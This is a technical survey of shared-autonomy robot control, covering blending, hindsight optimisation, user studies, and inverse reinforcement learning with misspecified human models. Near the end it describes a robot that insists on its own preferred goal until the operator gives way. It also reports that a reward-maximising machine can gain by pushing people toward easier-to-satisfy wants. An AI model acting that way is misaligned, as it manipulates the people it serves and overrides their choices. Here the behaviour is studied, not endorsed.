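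Using the whole belief makes sense when the possible goals require different amounts of help. Suppose goal A has a probability of 0.6 and needs an $\alpha$ of 0.9, while goal B has a probability of 0.4 and needs 0.2, and the loss is the squared error in $\alpha$. A controller that considers only A sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 and has an expected loss of $0.4 \times 0.7^2 = 0.196$. Choosing the probability-weighted average, 0.62, lowers the expected loss to 0.118.

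Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the best $\alpha$ falls as the entropy of the belief rises. The proof assumes that a more certain belief concentrates on the true goal, which may not happen if that goal is missing from the list. The fitted belief model was right 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way through a movement and 91.2% halfway through. If Dragan and Srinivasa's 16% threshold applied to this very different task, a complete takeover would slow the task at the quarter mark and save time by the halfway point.

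Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor around obstacles to a target. Two of the other conditions used earlier learned systems. One learns to assist without an explicit belief, and the other intervenes only when it estimates that the expert's action is better than the person's.

| Condition | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Participant sets $\alpha$ | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
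| Learned, no explicit belief | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| Learned, intervenes when the expert is better | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

BRACE started with an average $\alpha$ of 0.28 and raised it to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. It also had the best overall ratings, which Farhadi and colleagues attribute largely to a display of the inferred goal and the current level of assistance.

Both robot-arm tests simulated the arm and the operator. In one, the operator was the expert policy with random noise added. This suits blending particularly well because averaging with the expert removes some of the noise. In the other, a pick-and-place task with three similar bins, BRACE succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 74% and 68% for the two earlier systems.

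Training the belief and the assistance together raised success from 81.5% to 94.9% and cut the average time from 4.13 to 3.08 seconds, compared with freezing the belief model after its initial fit. The gain from joint training is hard to judge, however, because the frozen version may have had some other disadvantage. In a separate comparison, a version that always received equal probabilities for every goal took 3.96 seconds, slightly less than the frozen version, even though an accurate belief should be more useful than none.

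Joint training also shifts the belief's probability between goals whenever that improves the assistance, even if the belief then reflects the operator's intentions less accurately. An interface that displays the inferred goal can therefore mislead operators, who will read it as the robot's best guess about what they want.

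## Assisting while the goal is still uncertain

Blending needs a single command from the robot, so a blending controller usually picks the most likely goal and holds back until the evidence for it is strong. On a cluttered table, the evidence may stay weak until the hand has almost reached the object. Yet some movements help whatever the goal is. If every object lies ahead of the hand, moving forward is useful even before the controller can tell which one the operator wants.

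*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) presents a controller that looks for movements that help while the user's goal is still uncertain, and tests it on grasping. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2018) extends the work to human-robot teams.

### The goal as a hidden state

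In this formulation, the state consists of the arm's pose $x$, which the controller can observe, and the operator's goal $g$, which it can't observe and which stays the same throughout the task. Because part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The operator's inputs are the observations. After each input $u$, the controller updates its belief $b(g)$ about the goal and chooses a robot action $a$.

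If the controller knew the goal, it could compute $V_g(x)$, the lowest expected cost of reaching $g$ from $x$. Without that knowledge, it needs one policy $\pi$ that does well on average over the belief:

$$V^*(x,b) = \min_{\pi} \sum_g b(g)\, V_g^{\pi}(x,b)$$

Here $V_g^{\pi}$ is the expected cost of following $\pi$ when the goal is in fact $g$.

The exact solution is impractical to compute because the policy must specify an action for every belief that could arise, and each action affects what the operator does next. Even if the operator could push in only four directions, 20 pushes would allow about a trillion different histories, and a real joystick and arm have continuous inputs and states. The problem is hard even for a much simpler assistant that only suggests actions for a person to accept or reject. Javdani and colleagues cite a proof by Fern and Tadepalli that choosing these suggestions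 optimally is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### Swapping the minimum and the expectation

Hindsight optimisation avoids the problem by swapping the minimum and the expectation:

$$V^{HS}(x,b) = \sum_g b(g) \min_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}(x,b) = \sum_g b(g)\, V_g(x)$$

The controller now solves an ordinary decision process for each goal and averages the results. If $Q_g(x,u,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ after input $u$ and then acting optimally for $g$, it chooses the action that minimises

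$$\sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,u,a)$$

This value is never higher than the true cost. No policy has a lower cost for a particular goal than the best policy for that goal, so $V_g(x) \le V_g^{\pi}(x,b)$ for every $\pi$. Averaging over the goals preserves the inequality for every policy, including the one that solves the POMDP. The swap lets the controller use a different policy for each goal, as if someone were about to reveal which goal is correct.

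Suppose two equally likely cups are each 5 units from the hand and 6 units from each other, and cost equals distance travelled. Hindsight optimisation estimates the cost as 5. If the operator gave no further guidance, the arm would have to try one cup and, half the time, continue to the other, for an average cost of $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 11 = 8$. An underestimate doesn't change the controller's choice if it is equally large for every action, because the controller only ranks actions.

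Computing $Q_g$ also requires an assumption about what the operator will do next. Javdani and colleagues assume that the operator will stop steering and the robot will finish the task alone, so errors in the operator model can distort the belief but not the planning.

With their hand-written cost, which is a constant $c$ far from the target and falls linearly within a distance $\delta$ of it, the value has a simple formula. For a hand moving at unit speed at distance $d$ from the target,

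$$V(d) = \begin{cases} c\,(d - \delta/2) & d > \delta \\ c\,d^2/(2\delta) & d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

The controller moves the arm in the direction that lowers the average value fastest. The slope of $V$ is $c$ far from the target and $cd/\delta$ close to it. Each goal therefore pulls the hand with constant strength until the hand is within $\delta$ of the target, where the pull fades and the operator can adjust the final pose. If $\delta$ is 10 cm, the pull at 5 cm is half as strong. The arm's velocity is the operator's command plus this pull, whereas blending takes a weighted average of two commands.

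### Two cups

Let the gripper be at the origin, with one cup at (3, 4) and another at (−3, 4). Both are 5 units away. Compare a move of one unit straight ahead with a move of one unit towards the right cup:

| Move | Distance left to the right cup | Distance left to the left cup |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Towards the right cup | 4.00 | 4.82 |

If $p$ is the belief in the right cup, moving towards it leaves an expected distance of $4.00p + 4.82(1-p)$. Moving straight ahead leaves 4.24, which is better unless $p$ exceeds about 0.70.

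A controller that can choose any direction turns the arm gradually as $p$ changes. It adds the unit vectors pointing from the hand to each cup, weighted by the cups' probabilities, to get $(0.6(2p-1),\ 0.8)$. The arm heads straight forward at $p = 0.5$, 17 degrees to the right at $p = 0.7$, and 37 degrees to the right, directly at the right-hand cup, at $p = 1$.

If the cups were instead directly to the left and right of the hand, the assistance toward each would cancel when both were equally likely, and the net assistance would grow in proportion to $2p - 1$, similar to blending with a confidence-based share. At even odds, the same rule therefore gives nearly full help in the earlier position and none in this one.

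The shape of the cost function also affects where the hand stops. An earlier system by Hauser minimised expected squared distance, so the best position was the average of the goal positions, weighted by their probabilities. With a belief of 0.7 in the right cup, the hand would stop between the cups at (1.2, 4). With the cost used by Javdani and colleagues, moving right from that point still lowers the expected cost, so the hand continues until it is close to the right cup.

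### Why it never gathers information

Hindsight optimisation places no value on making the goal clearer, because it assumes the goal will be known from the next step. Suppose the hand has reached (0, 4), midway between the two cups, and each cup is equally likely to be the goal. Moving one unit to the right would leave a distance of 2 or 4, which averages 3, the same as staying put. The controller therefore keeps the hand still until the operator gives input. If the operator gave none, an exact solution would move the hand to try one of the cups instead of waiting forever.

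The same limitation appears when a plate stands directly behind a cup. The operator pushes forward to reach either one, so the pushes give little evidence of which they want. A controller designed to gather information might shift the hand to one side, where the two goals would require different pushes, but hindsight optimisation never takes a detour for that purpose.

Javdani and colleagues argue that in shared autonomy, it is rarely worth having the robot act just to learn the operator's goal. Uncertainty does no harm when several goals call for the same movement, and the operator's steering reveals the goal when they call for different ones. They also cite research suggesting that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

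Their argument is weaker for a joystick with modes, because an operator in the up-down mode cannot show a preference for left or right. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, take the opposite approach. Their algorithm selects the control mode in which the operator's movement would best distinguish the goals. For the two cups, that would be a mode with left-right movement. In a pilot study, eight people varied widely in how they requested this help, but mostly requested it early in a task.

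### Grasping

The 2015 study compared hindsight optimisation with blending. Both controllers inferred the goal the same way, and the blending controller based its confidence on the distance to the nearest target. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each controller. They moved the arm in all three directions with two joysticks, without switching modes, and the assistance rotated the hand.

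Participants were faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021). The advantage was larger on the trials that had taken longest with blending. But random variation alone tends to produce this pattern, because an unusually slow blending trial also increases the difference between the two controllers.

Participants recognised that they were faster with hindsight optimisation, but they felt less in control (p = 0.007). When they rated how much they agreed that they would like to use each system, on a seven-point scale, they averaged 4.10 for hindsight optimisation and 4.90 for blending. When asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), they averaged 2.90. Neither result was statistically significant. One participant got faster with practice but added, "I still don't like feeling it has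 a mind of its own."

With ten participants, such a study can reliably detect only differences at least about as large as their standard deviation across participants. The time saving was about 1.1 standard deviations, large enough to detect, but small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. For the choice between controllers, a rough 95% interval for the average rating runs from 1.6 to 4.2. This includes the neutral rating of 4, so the study does not establish that people prefer blending, but a clear average preference for hindsight optimisation is unlikely in this group.

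Javdani and colleagues also examined the recorded movements. Some people who liked the new controller let the arm move mostly on its own and gave input only to correct it. One never gave input along an axis on which the arm was already approaching all three objects. People who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. In one such recording, the operator's input sometimes opposed even the command the controller would have given if it had known the goal. Better inference would not have removed that disagreement, because it came from the cost function used to determine how the arm should move.

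### Feeding

The second study used a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, with a two-axis joystick and three modes. Participants had to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The arm then speared the bite and served it automatically. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and excluded one who had not understood the instructions. Another participant missed the blending trials because one of the robot's fingers broke.

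Two others missed one attempt each because of technical problems. The remaining participants made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. Under full autonomy, the robot chose a bite without asking which one the person wanted. The table compares hindsight optimisation with the other three methods.

| Hindsight optimisation | Compared with blending | Compared with direct control | Compared with full autonomy |
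|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | higher (p = 0.0498) | higher (p = 0.021) | no significant difference |
| Time | shorter (p < 0.001) | shorter (p < 0.001) | longer (p = 0.001) |
| Mode switches | fewer (p < 0.001) | fewer (p < 0.001) | no significant difference |
| Joystick input | less (p < 0.001) | less (p < 0.001) | more (p < 0.001) |
| Feeling of control | lower (p < 0.001) | lower (p = 0.008) | higher (p < 0.001) |
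| Preference ranking | higher (p = 0.006) | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes with hindsight optimisation. Blending reduced joystick input compared with direct control but did not significantly change success, time or mode switches. Hindsight optimisation had a higher success rate than blending, but the difference only just reached significance, so it is weaker evidence than the differences in time and effort.

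Blending did badly because it helped too late. It provided assistance only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, while participants using hindsight optimisation finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds on average. The tedious part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start and required several mode switches, and one participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me."

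The comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage of waiting for a confident prediction. The blending controller again measured confidence by distance, so it could not help far from the food, however clear the operator's intention was. A rule based on the belief might have started helping earlier. The fork also had to point down for every bite, so a controller could have provided the most useful help without inferring the goal. Hindsight optimisation found that movement automatically, but a designer could also have programmed it by hand.

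Participants tended to rank direct control above full autonomy, although direct control was slower and required more effort. Many disliked being unable to choose their food under full autonomy. Hindsight optimisation had a slightly higher average success rate than full autonomy, possibly because participants could make small corrections. When the camera located a bite wrongly, some people managed to move the fork to the right place, even though the controller kept pulling it back.

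### Gift-wrapping

In the third study, the person and the robot had separate bodies. The person tied a ribbon round each of four boxes in a row on a table while HERB, a two-armed robot, stamped them. They could not work on the same box at once. For each box that the person might be working on, the controller computed the cost of reaching the nearest other box. It then averaged these costs, weighted by its estimated probabilities for the person's choice.

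The researchers compared this controller with two others. One predicted the person's box, committed to a different one once its confidence reached 50%, and did not reconsider until it had finished stamping. The other stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The researchers recruited 28 people, excluded two for not following directions, and left five more out of the distance measurements because of tracking errors.

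| Average | Fixed order | Predict, then commit | Hindsight optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's working time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

A collision meant the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. This never happened with hindsight optimisation, while the controller that committed itself spent 0.44% of the time in collision (p = 0.027). People also waited less than with the fixed order, 0.46 seconds compared with 1.62 (p = 0.048), a difference of about a second on a task that took roughly a minute.

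The whole task took longer with hindsight optimisation than with either alternative. According to the abstract of the 2018 version, the method "achieves goals faster" than predicting first, but this was true only when the person steered the arm. The other two controllers could use a motion planner that optimised a complete stamping movement, whereas hindsight optimisation kept adjusting its path and moved more slowly. The longer times may come from the motion planning rather than the treatment of uncertainty. Participants gave lower ratings after a collision (p = 0.018), but the choice of controller made no significant difference to ratings once the analysis accounted for collisions.

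### Why speed and control came apart

In both steering studies, people felt less in control with the faster controller than with blending. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) explains this with the comparator model from cognitive science. People compare the result they expected from an action with what happens, and feel less in control when the two noticeably differ.

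The two-cup example shows how efficient assistance can still produce such a mismatch. Suppose the operator wants the right-hand cup and pushes towards it at one unit per second, while the system still assigns both cups equal probability. Hindsight optimisation adds 0.8 units per second straight ahead. The hand then approaches the cup at 1.64 units per second instead of 1, but it travels 16 degrees to the left of where the operator pushed.

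Collier and colleagues had 24 people steer an arm to an object with the robot's share of control set at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The robot determined only the direction of movement, and the arm stopped whenever the joystick was idle. Even so, people felt less in control as the robot's share increased. They felt more in control on trials with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). This correlation does not show that efficiency itself reduces the feeling of control, because increasing the robot's share both shortens the path and redirects the operator's commands.

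The participants could then set the robot's share with a dial. The share averaged about 0.5 in 54% of trials and about 1 in 20%. The dial started each trial at 0.5, so many people may have accepted the default. In two thirds of the trials, they did not adjust it after the trial began. The researchers had also told them that time did not matter.

People don't always reject assistance that makes them feel less in control. In the feeding study, participants ranked hindsight optimisation above blending even though they felt less in control with it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that people gave up control more willingly when it spared them the mode switches needed to turn the fork. The grasping study didn't require such switches.

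The participants also differed, as everyone in the grasping study had worked with robots and the feeding study recruited from the local community. *AssistDLO* (2026), which studied the remote handling of flexible objects such as cables, found that novices preferred physical assistance, while experts preferred visual aids that left the steering to them. Either the task or the participants' experience could explain why preferences changed between the two studies by Javdani and colleagues.

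More practice might make people like the assistance better, as one participant in the grasping study suggested. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm for three weeks. Full autonomy required less effort than manual control, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Collier and colleagues also warn against applying their own findings to disabled people, who may experience control differently.

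### Rivals from 2025 and 2026

Later studies test other controllers on other tasks, so they are not direct replications. Several reduce assistance when the goal is unclear. In the two-cup example, the entropy rule of Genua and colleagues would give no help at even odds and only 12% of full weight at a belief of 0.7, while hindsight optimisation would already be moving the hand forward. In their study, the robot's average share of control was 0.68 with this rule and 0.23 with the takeover method, although participants felt about equally in control with both.

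Farhadi and colleagues prove that the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty rises, but their proof assumes that extra assistance becomes more valuable as the belief becomes more concentrated. This need not be true when one movement serves both cups equally well, so the two-cup example does not contradict their proof. They discuss hindsight optimisation as an earlier approach but do not include it in their experiments.

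*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. An efficient movement may not show the operator which goal the robot has inferred, so the robot favors movements that would be likely for that goal and unlikely for any other. If it has inferred the right-hand cup and gives equal weight to clarity and progress, the best first move is about 60 degrees to the right of straight ahead, compared with 37 degrees for the direct path. The operator can then release the joystick, and the robot completes the movement. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, participants understood the robot's belief better and put in less effort than with standard assistance.

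Fu and colleagues keep the assistance weak. Their system helps only when its belief in a goal exceeds 0.8, and the robot's share of control is then just 0.1. Twelve participants took about as long as with direct control but spent less of that time steering, and 11 of them preferred the system to the three alternatives. One alternative let people state their goal aloud, so the system didn't have to infer it. Eight participants still liked that one least, and some complained that it resisted their inputs.

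In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues used a camera on the arm to find the possible goals. In a shelving task, most of their 18 participants preferred this assistance, although they rated their control at 4.61 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for direct control. Three people preferred direct control in every task, including one in which assistance was clearly faster. Preferences also varied in *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a study of people driving a telepresence robot. Shared control and manual switching between control modes performed about equally well. People who preferred switching often said they felt more in control, while those who preferred shared control said it took less effort.

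### A cost function set by hand

Javdani and colleagues used the hand-written distance cost, which left out obstacles and mode switches, in all three of their studies. Their results support assisting before the goal is certain, but they do not show whether a learned reward would predict or help people better. The researchers suggest giving rotation and mode switches their own costs, since these caused operators the most trouble.

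The newer systems leave the same question open. Liu and colleagues model the operator with a hand-written reward equal to progress minus effort, and note that its parameters could be learned from demonstrations. Belsare and colleagues combine the joystick's direction, weighted 0.3, with the distance to each object, weighted 0.7. They chose these weights in a small pilot study.

*HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) provides suitable recordings of 24 people using a six-axis robot arm in an eating task. The data include joystick commands, eye movements, muscle signals and the robot's joint positions. Because the robot was assisting, anyone fitting a cost function to these data would have to model the operator's commands rather than the arm's path.

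## When people do not behave as the model assumes

Predicting an operator's commands from a cost function requires an assumption about how people turn costs into commands. The usual assumption, noisy rationality, is that operators know how the arm will respond, make mistakes at random, and steer as if the robot were not assisting them. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier research that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. Some of these differences do little harm to the inference, while others can reverse its conclusion.

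### Misjudging how the device responds

Suppose the left-right axis of a joystick is reversed and the operator doesn't know. They want cup A, on the left, so they push left, but the robot's hand moves right. A controller that assumes the operator knows about the reversal treats these pushes as deliberate moves to the right. With the costs from the earlier two-cup example, after three pushes the controller assigns a probability of 0.95 to the wrong cup.

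Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such commands as sensible choices based on a mistaken idea of the device. They ask people to perform tasks with known rewards and fit what each person seems to believe about the dynamics. For task $i$, they assume the soft policy

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q_i(s,a)}, \qquad Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T_\phi(s' \mid s,a)\big(R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big)$$

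These are the soft Bellman equations of maximum causal entropy, but the reward $R_i$ is now known and the transition probabilities $T_\phi$ are unknown. The algorithm looks for beliefs $T_\phi$ and action-values $Q_i$ that make the recorded actions likely, and penalises violations of the second equation.

The algorithm needs data from several tasks to infer what a person expects each button to do. If the person always heads for the same target, the algorithm can attribute any button press to a belief that the button leads straight there. This explanation fails when the targets are in different places, because one button cannot plausibly lead to all of them.

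To assist, the controller works out where the operator expected command $a^h$ to take the device, and executes the action that really goes there:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_\phi(\cdot \mid s, a^h)\,\|\,T^{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s, a')\big)$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. For the reversed joystick, this rule swaps left and right. The controller can apply it without an estimate of which cup the operator wants.

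In simulation, the method recovered the beliefs of a user who mixed up the buttons for moving around a 7 × 7 grid. This was much easier when the user confused them in the same way everywhere. Another simulated user steered an object as if it had no inertia, so it oscillated around the target or left the area. The fitted model matched that belief, and with corrected commands the object tended to go straight to the target. Both tests used 1,000 demonstrations per task. Reddy and colleagues also found that maximum causal entropy failed to learn the reward of a user with mixed-up buttons when it assumed the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used the fitted beliefs.

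Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in balanced order. Unassisted players tended to crash, as though they underestimated gravity, and a slower version of the game's physics best explained their actions. Assistance raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate (both p < 0.0001). Players also switched between actions more often with assistance, 84 times a minute compared with 18 without it.

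| Agreement, out of 7 | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 (not significant) |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |

This does not show that the players held false beliefs. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also do better in a slower game, and the assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might also know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real dynamics are too hard to think through. A comparison with assistance that only slowed the craft would have helped show whether the lower speed explained the improvement.

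The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same. Once an operator has learned that the joystick is reversed, a controller that keeps swapping left and right will send the hand the wrong way again.

### Separating flawed planning from preferences

Reddy and colleagues could identify mistaken beliefs because they already knew the rewards. They also tried a variant of an earlier algorithm that estimates rewards and beliefs together. The variant did better than chance but much worse than their own method.

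There is a general reason for this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including every bias and limitation. Observation reveals only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For an operator who always steers to the cup, all of these pairs fit:

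| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| chooses the best action | wants the cup |
| chooses the worst action | wants to avoid the cup |
| steers to the cup whatever the reward | indifferent to everything |
| considers only the immediate reward | enjoys each of these pushes for its own sake |

Even with a correct model of how a person chooses actions, their reward can be ambiguous, but researchers can reduce this ambiguity by observing the person in new conditions. More observation does not help when the person's planner, the process that turns a reward into actions, is also unknown. Any reward can then be paired with a planner so that the pair predicts the same action as the true one in every situation. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

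Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a pair becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, "apply the planner to the reward". Another short addition turns that into a program for one of the absurd pairs, such as the one whose planner ignores its reward. The absurd pairs therefore need programs at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short addition, so simplicity cannot determine whether the operator wants the cup or wants to avoid it.

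Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages in which these additions are short. They also conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation.

Assuming a short list of goals and noisy rationality rules out an operator who always chooses the worst action, a possibility no engineer would take seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. In practice, the difficulty is choosing between two believable explanations. An operator who always stops three centimetres short of the cup may want the clearance or may misjudge depth on a camera image. The robot should keep the gap in the first case and close it in the second.

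One approach is to specify the possible flaws in people's decision-making in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and co-workers that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another approach is to learn from data how people plan. Skalse credits Rohin Shah and co-workers with pioneering this approach, which still needs a starting point, such as examples with known rewards or the assumption that people are close to noisily rational.

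Evidence about how the person reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour would distinguish them. For the operator who stops short, a depth-perception test would provide similar evidence.

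### How much error can the inference tolerate?

Even a good model of the person will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors leave the inferred reward usable, assuming unlimited data. In the strongest case, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. In a weaker case, it has the same best policies but may rank the others wrongly.

| Error | Assumes optimal behaviour | Assumes noisy rationality | Assumes maximum causal entropy |
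|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong level of consistency | no guarantee | correct ranking | correct ranking |
| Other mistakes, but the best action is still the most common in every state | no guarantee | correct best policies | no general guarantee |
| Wrong discount factor | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Wrong transition probabilities | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A noisily rational model can still infer the right goal when a tremor makes the operator push the wrong way 40% of the time and the right way 60%. But if the operator has a habit of pushing once too often on reaching the cup, the most common action in that state is a mistake, and the model infers that the operator wants to overshoot.

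Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the resulting errors can be. They used a distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. Even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, at a distance of about 0.5. A similar problem arises when a reward is reused in a new environment. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a designer is unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right.

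Small errors in the observed policy can be worse still. Suppose one person chooses to be at the cup 50.5% of the time and another 49.5%. Under noisy rationality, the first slightly prefers being there and the second being elsewhere. Their policies differ by one percentage point, but their rewards are opposites, at a distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy, has this weakness.

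These are worst cases, and the distance does not measure how strongly a person feels. Someone who is almost indifferent loses very little if the robot gets their preference backwards. However, a person who cares a lot but is very unreliable would produce the same data.

A wrong discount factor can also do only modest damage. Suppose an operator is equally likely to go for a bowl one push away and a cup four pushes away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cup must be worth $1/0.9^3 = 1.37$ times as much as the bowl, and with 0.95, 1.17 times as much. Both discount factors imply that the operator values the cup more.

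The worst cases depend on rewards whose parts cancel at one discount factor but not at another. Skalse and Abate (2022) note that their discount-factor result does not apply if the designer knows that the reward comes from a single transition. A system with a list of goals, each rewarded once on arrival, comes close to meeting this condition. The exception no longer applies when the reward also depends on whether a cup tilts or the arm comes near the face.

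### Operators who follow the robot's lead

Jain and Argall's filter allowed for the operator to change goals, but at a fixed rate, regardless of what the robot did. In practice the robot sometimes causes the change, as when an operator who wanted the bottle on the left settles for the one on the right because the robot keeps moving towards it.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) models an operator who may adopt the robot's goal. The operator infers that goal from the robot's last few moves. At each step, they switch to it with probability $q$, called their adaptability, and otherwise keep their own goal. The robot maintains a joint belief about the operator's goal and $q$. If the robot moves toward a different goal and the operator still pursues their own, the robot assigns more probability to low values of $q$.

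The model is meant for cases where the robot has good reason to prefer a different goal from the operator's, for instance because the operator has chosen an unstable grasp. In the study, the better goal was worth 11 and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32. If the operator reads the robot's intention correctly, disagreement lasts $1/q$ steps on average. Ignoring discounting and the length of the task, insisting therefore loses an average of 0.43 when $q$ is 0.75 and 1.28 when it is 0.25. Since the better goal is worth only 1 more, the robot should insist when $q$ is 0.75 and give way when it is 0.25.

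The penalty for disagreement is essential because the robot alone moves the arm, and the joystick only provides evidence about the operator's goal. Without the penalty, a robot that maximised task performance would ignore the operator altogether.

Nikolaidis and colleagues had 51 people each clear two bottles from a table three times. They asked each person which bottle he or she wanted to take first, then set the other as the better goal. Each person worked with one of three robots: one that always went to the better bottle, one that followed the person's preference, and one that adapted as described.

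With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people went to the better bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the last trial. With the robot that followed their preference, only 2 of 17 changed. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always went to the better bottle (p = 0.010). Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the one that followed people's preferences, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

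Two features of the study may exaggerate the result. The participants had no real reason to care which bottle came first, so they lost nothing by giving way. The researchers also describe warning people that the robot "has a mind of its own" only for the two robots that responded to them. People with the third robot may have trusted it less partly because they had not been warned.

When a person changes goals under pressure from the robot, the change is also ambiguous evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that maximises its estimate of someone's reward can sometimes gain by pushing them to act as if they wanted something easier to achieve. In the bottle study, the researchers defined which goal was better. A robot relying only on its own estimate of this could treat an operator's giving in as agreement.

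### When an optimal demonstration is a poor lesson

Operators may also change their behaviour because they know the machine is learning from it. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee might open the cupboard with the spare beans, although making the coffee does not require it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would have to explain this extra step as a preference.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model the interaction between a human and a robot as a game in which both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state and both of their actions. Only the human knows $\theta$, and the robot starts with a prior over it. Because they share this reward, the robot has an incentive to learn $\theta$ and the human has an incentive to teach it. If the human wants coffee, the robot should fetch coffee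 for the human rather than want coffee itself.

Their main example has two rounds. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, with every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. First the human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

An expert who considers only the first round makes two paperclips whenever $\theta$ is above 0.5. A robot that expects this infers that $\theta$ lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, takes the average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. For a human with $\theta = 0.51$, the results are:

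| Demonstration | Human's own reward | Robot's output | Reward from the robot's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two paperclips | 1.02 | 90 paperclips | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The optimal demonstration earns 0.02 more in the first round but loses 4.1 in the second. In general, making two paperclips leads to a total of $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$, and making one of each leads to 51. The human should therefore make one of each when $\theta$ is below 51/92 (about 0.55) and, by symmetry, above 41/92 (about 0.45). The expert's demonstration is poor because someone who barely prefers paperclips makes the same choice as someone who cares about nothing else.

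Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a simulated grid, with a robot that used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The expert demonstration went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration trades reward $w \cdot f(\tau)$ against its distance from the feature totals $\mu_w$ that the robot expects under the true weights $w$:

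$$\tau = \arg\max_{\tau} \; w \cdot f(\tau) - \eta\,\|\mu_w - f(\tau)\|^2$$

The resulting path visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 random rewards, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, but human operators do not.

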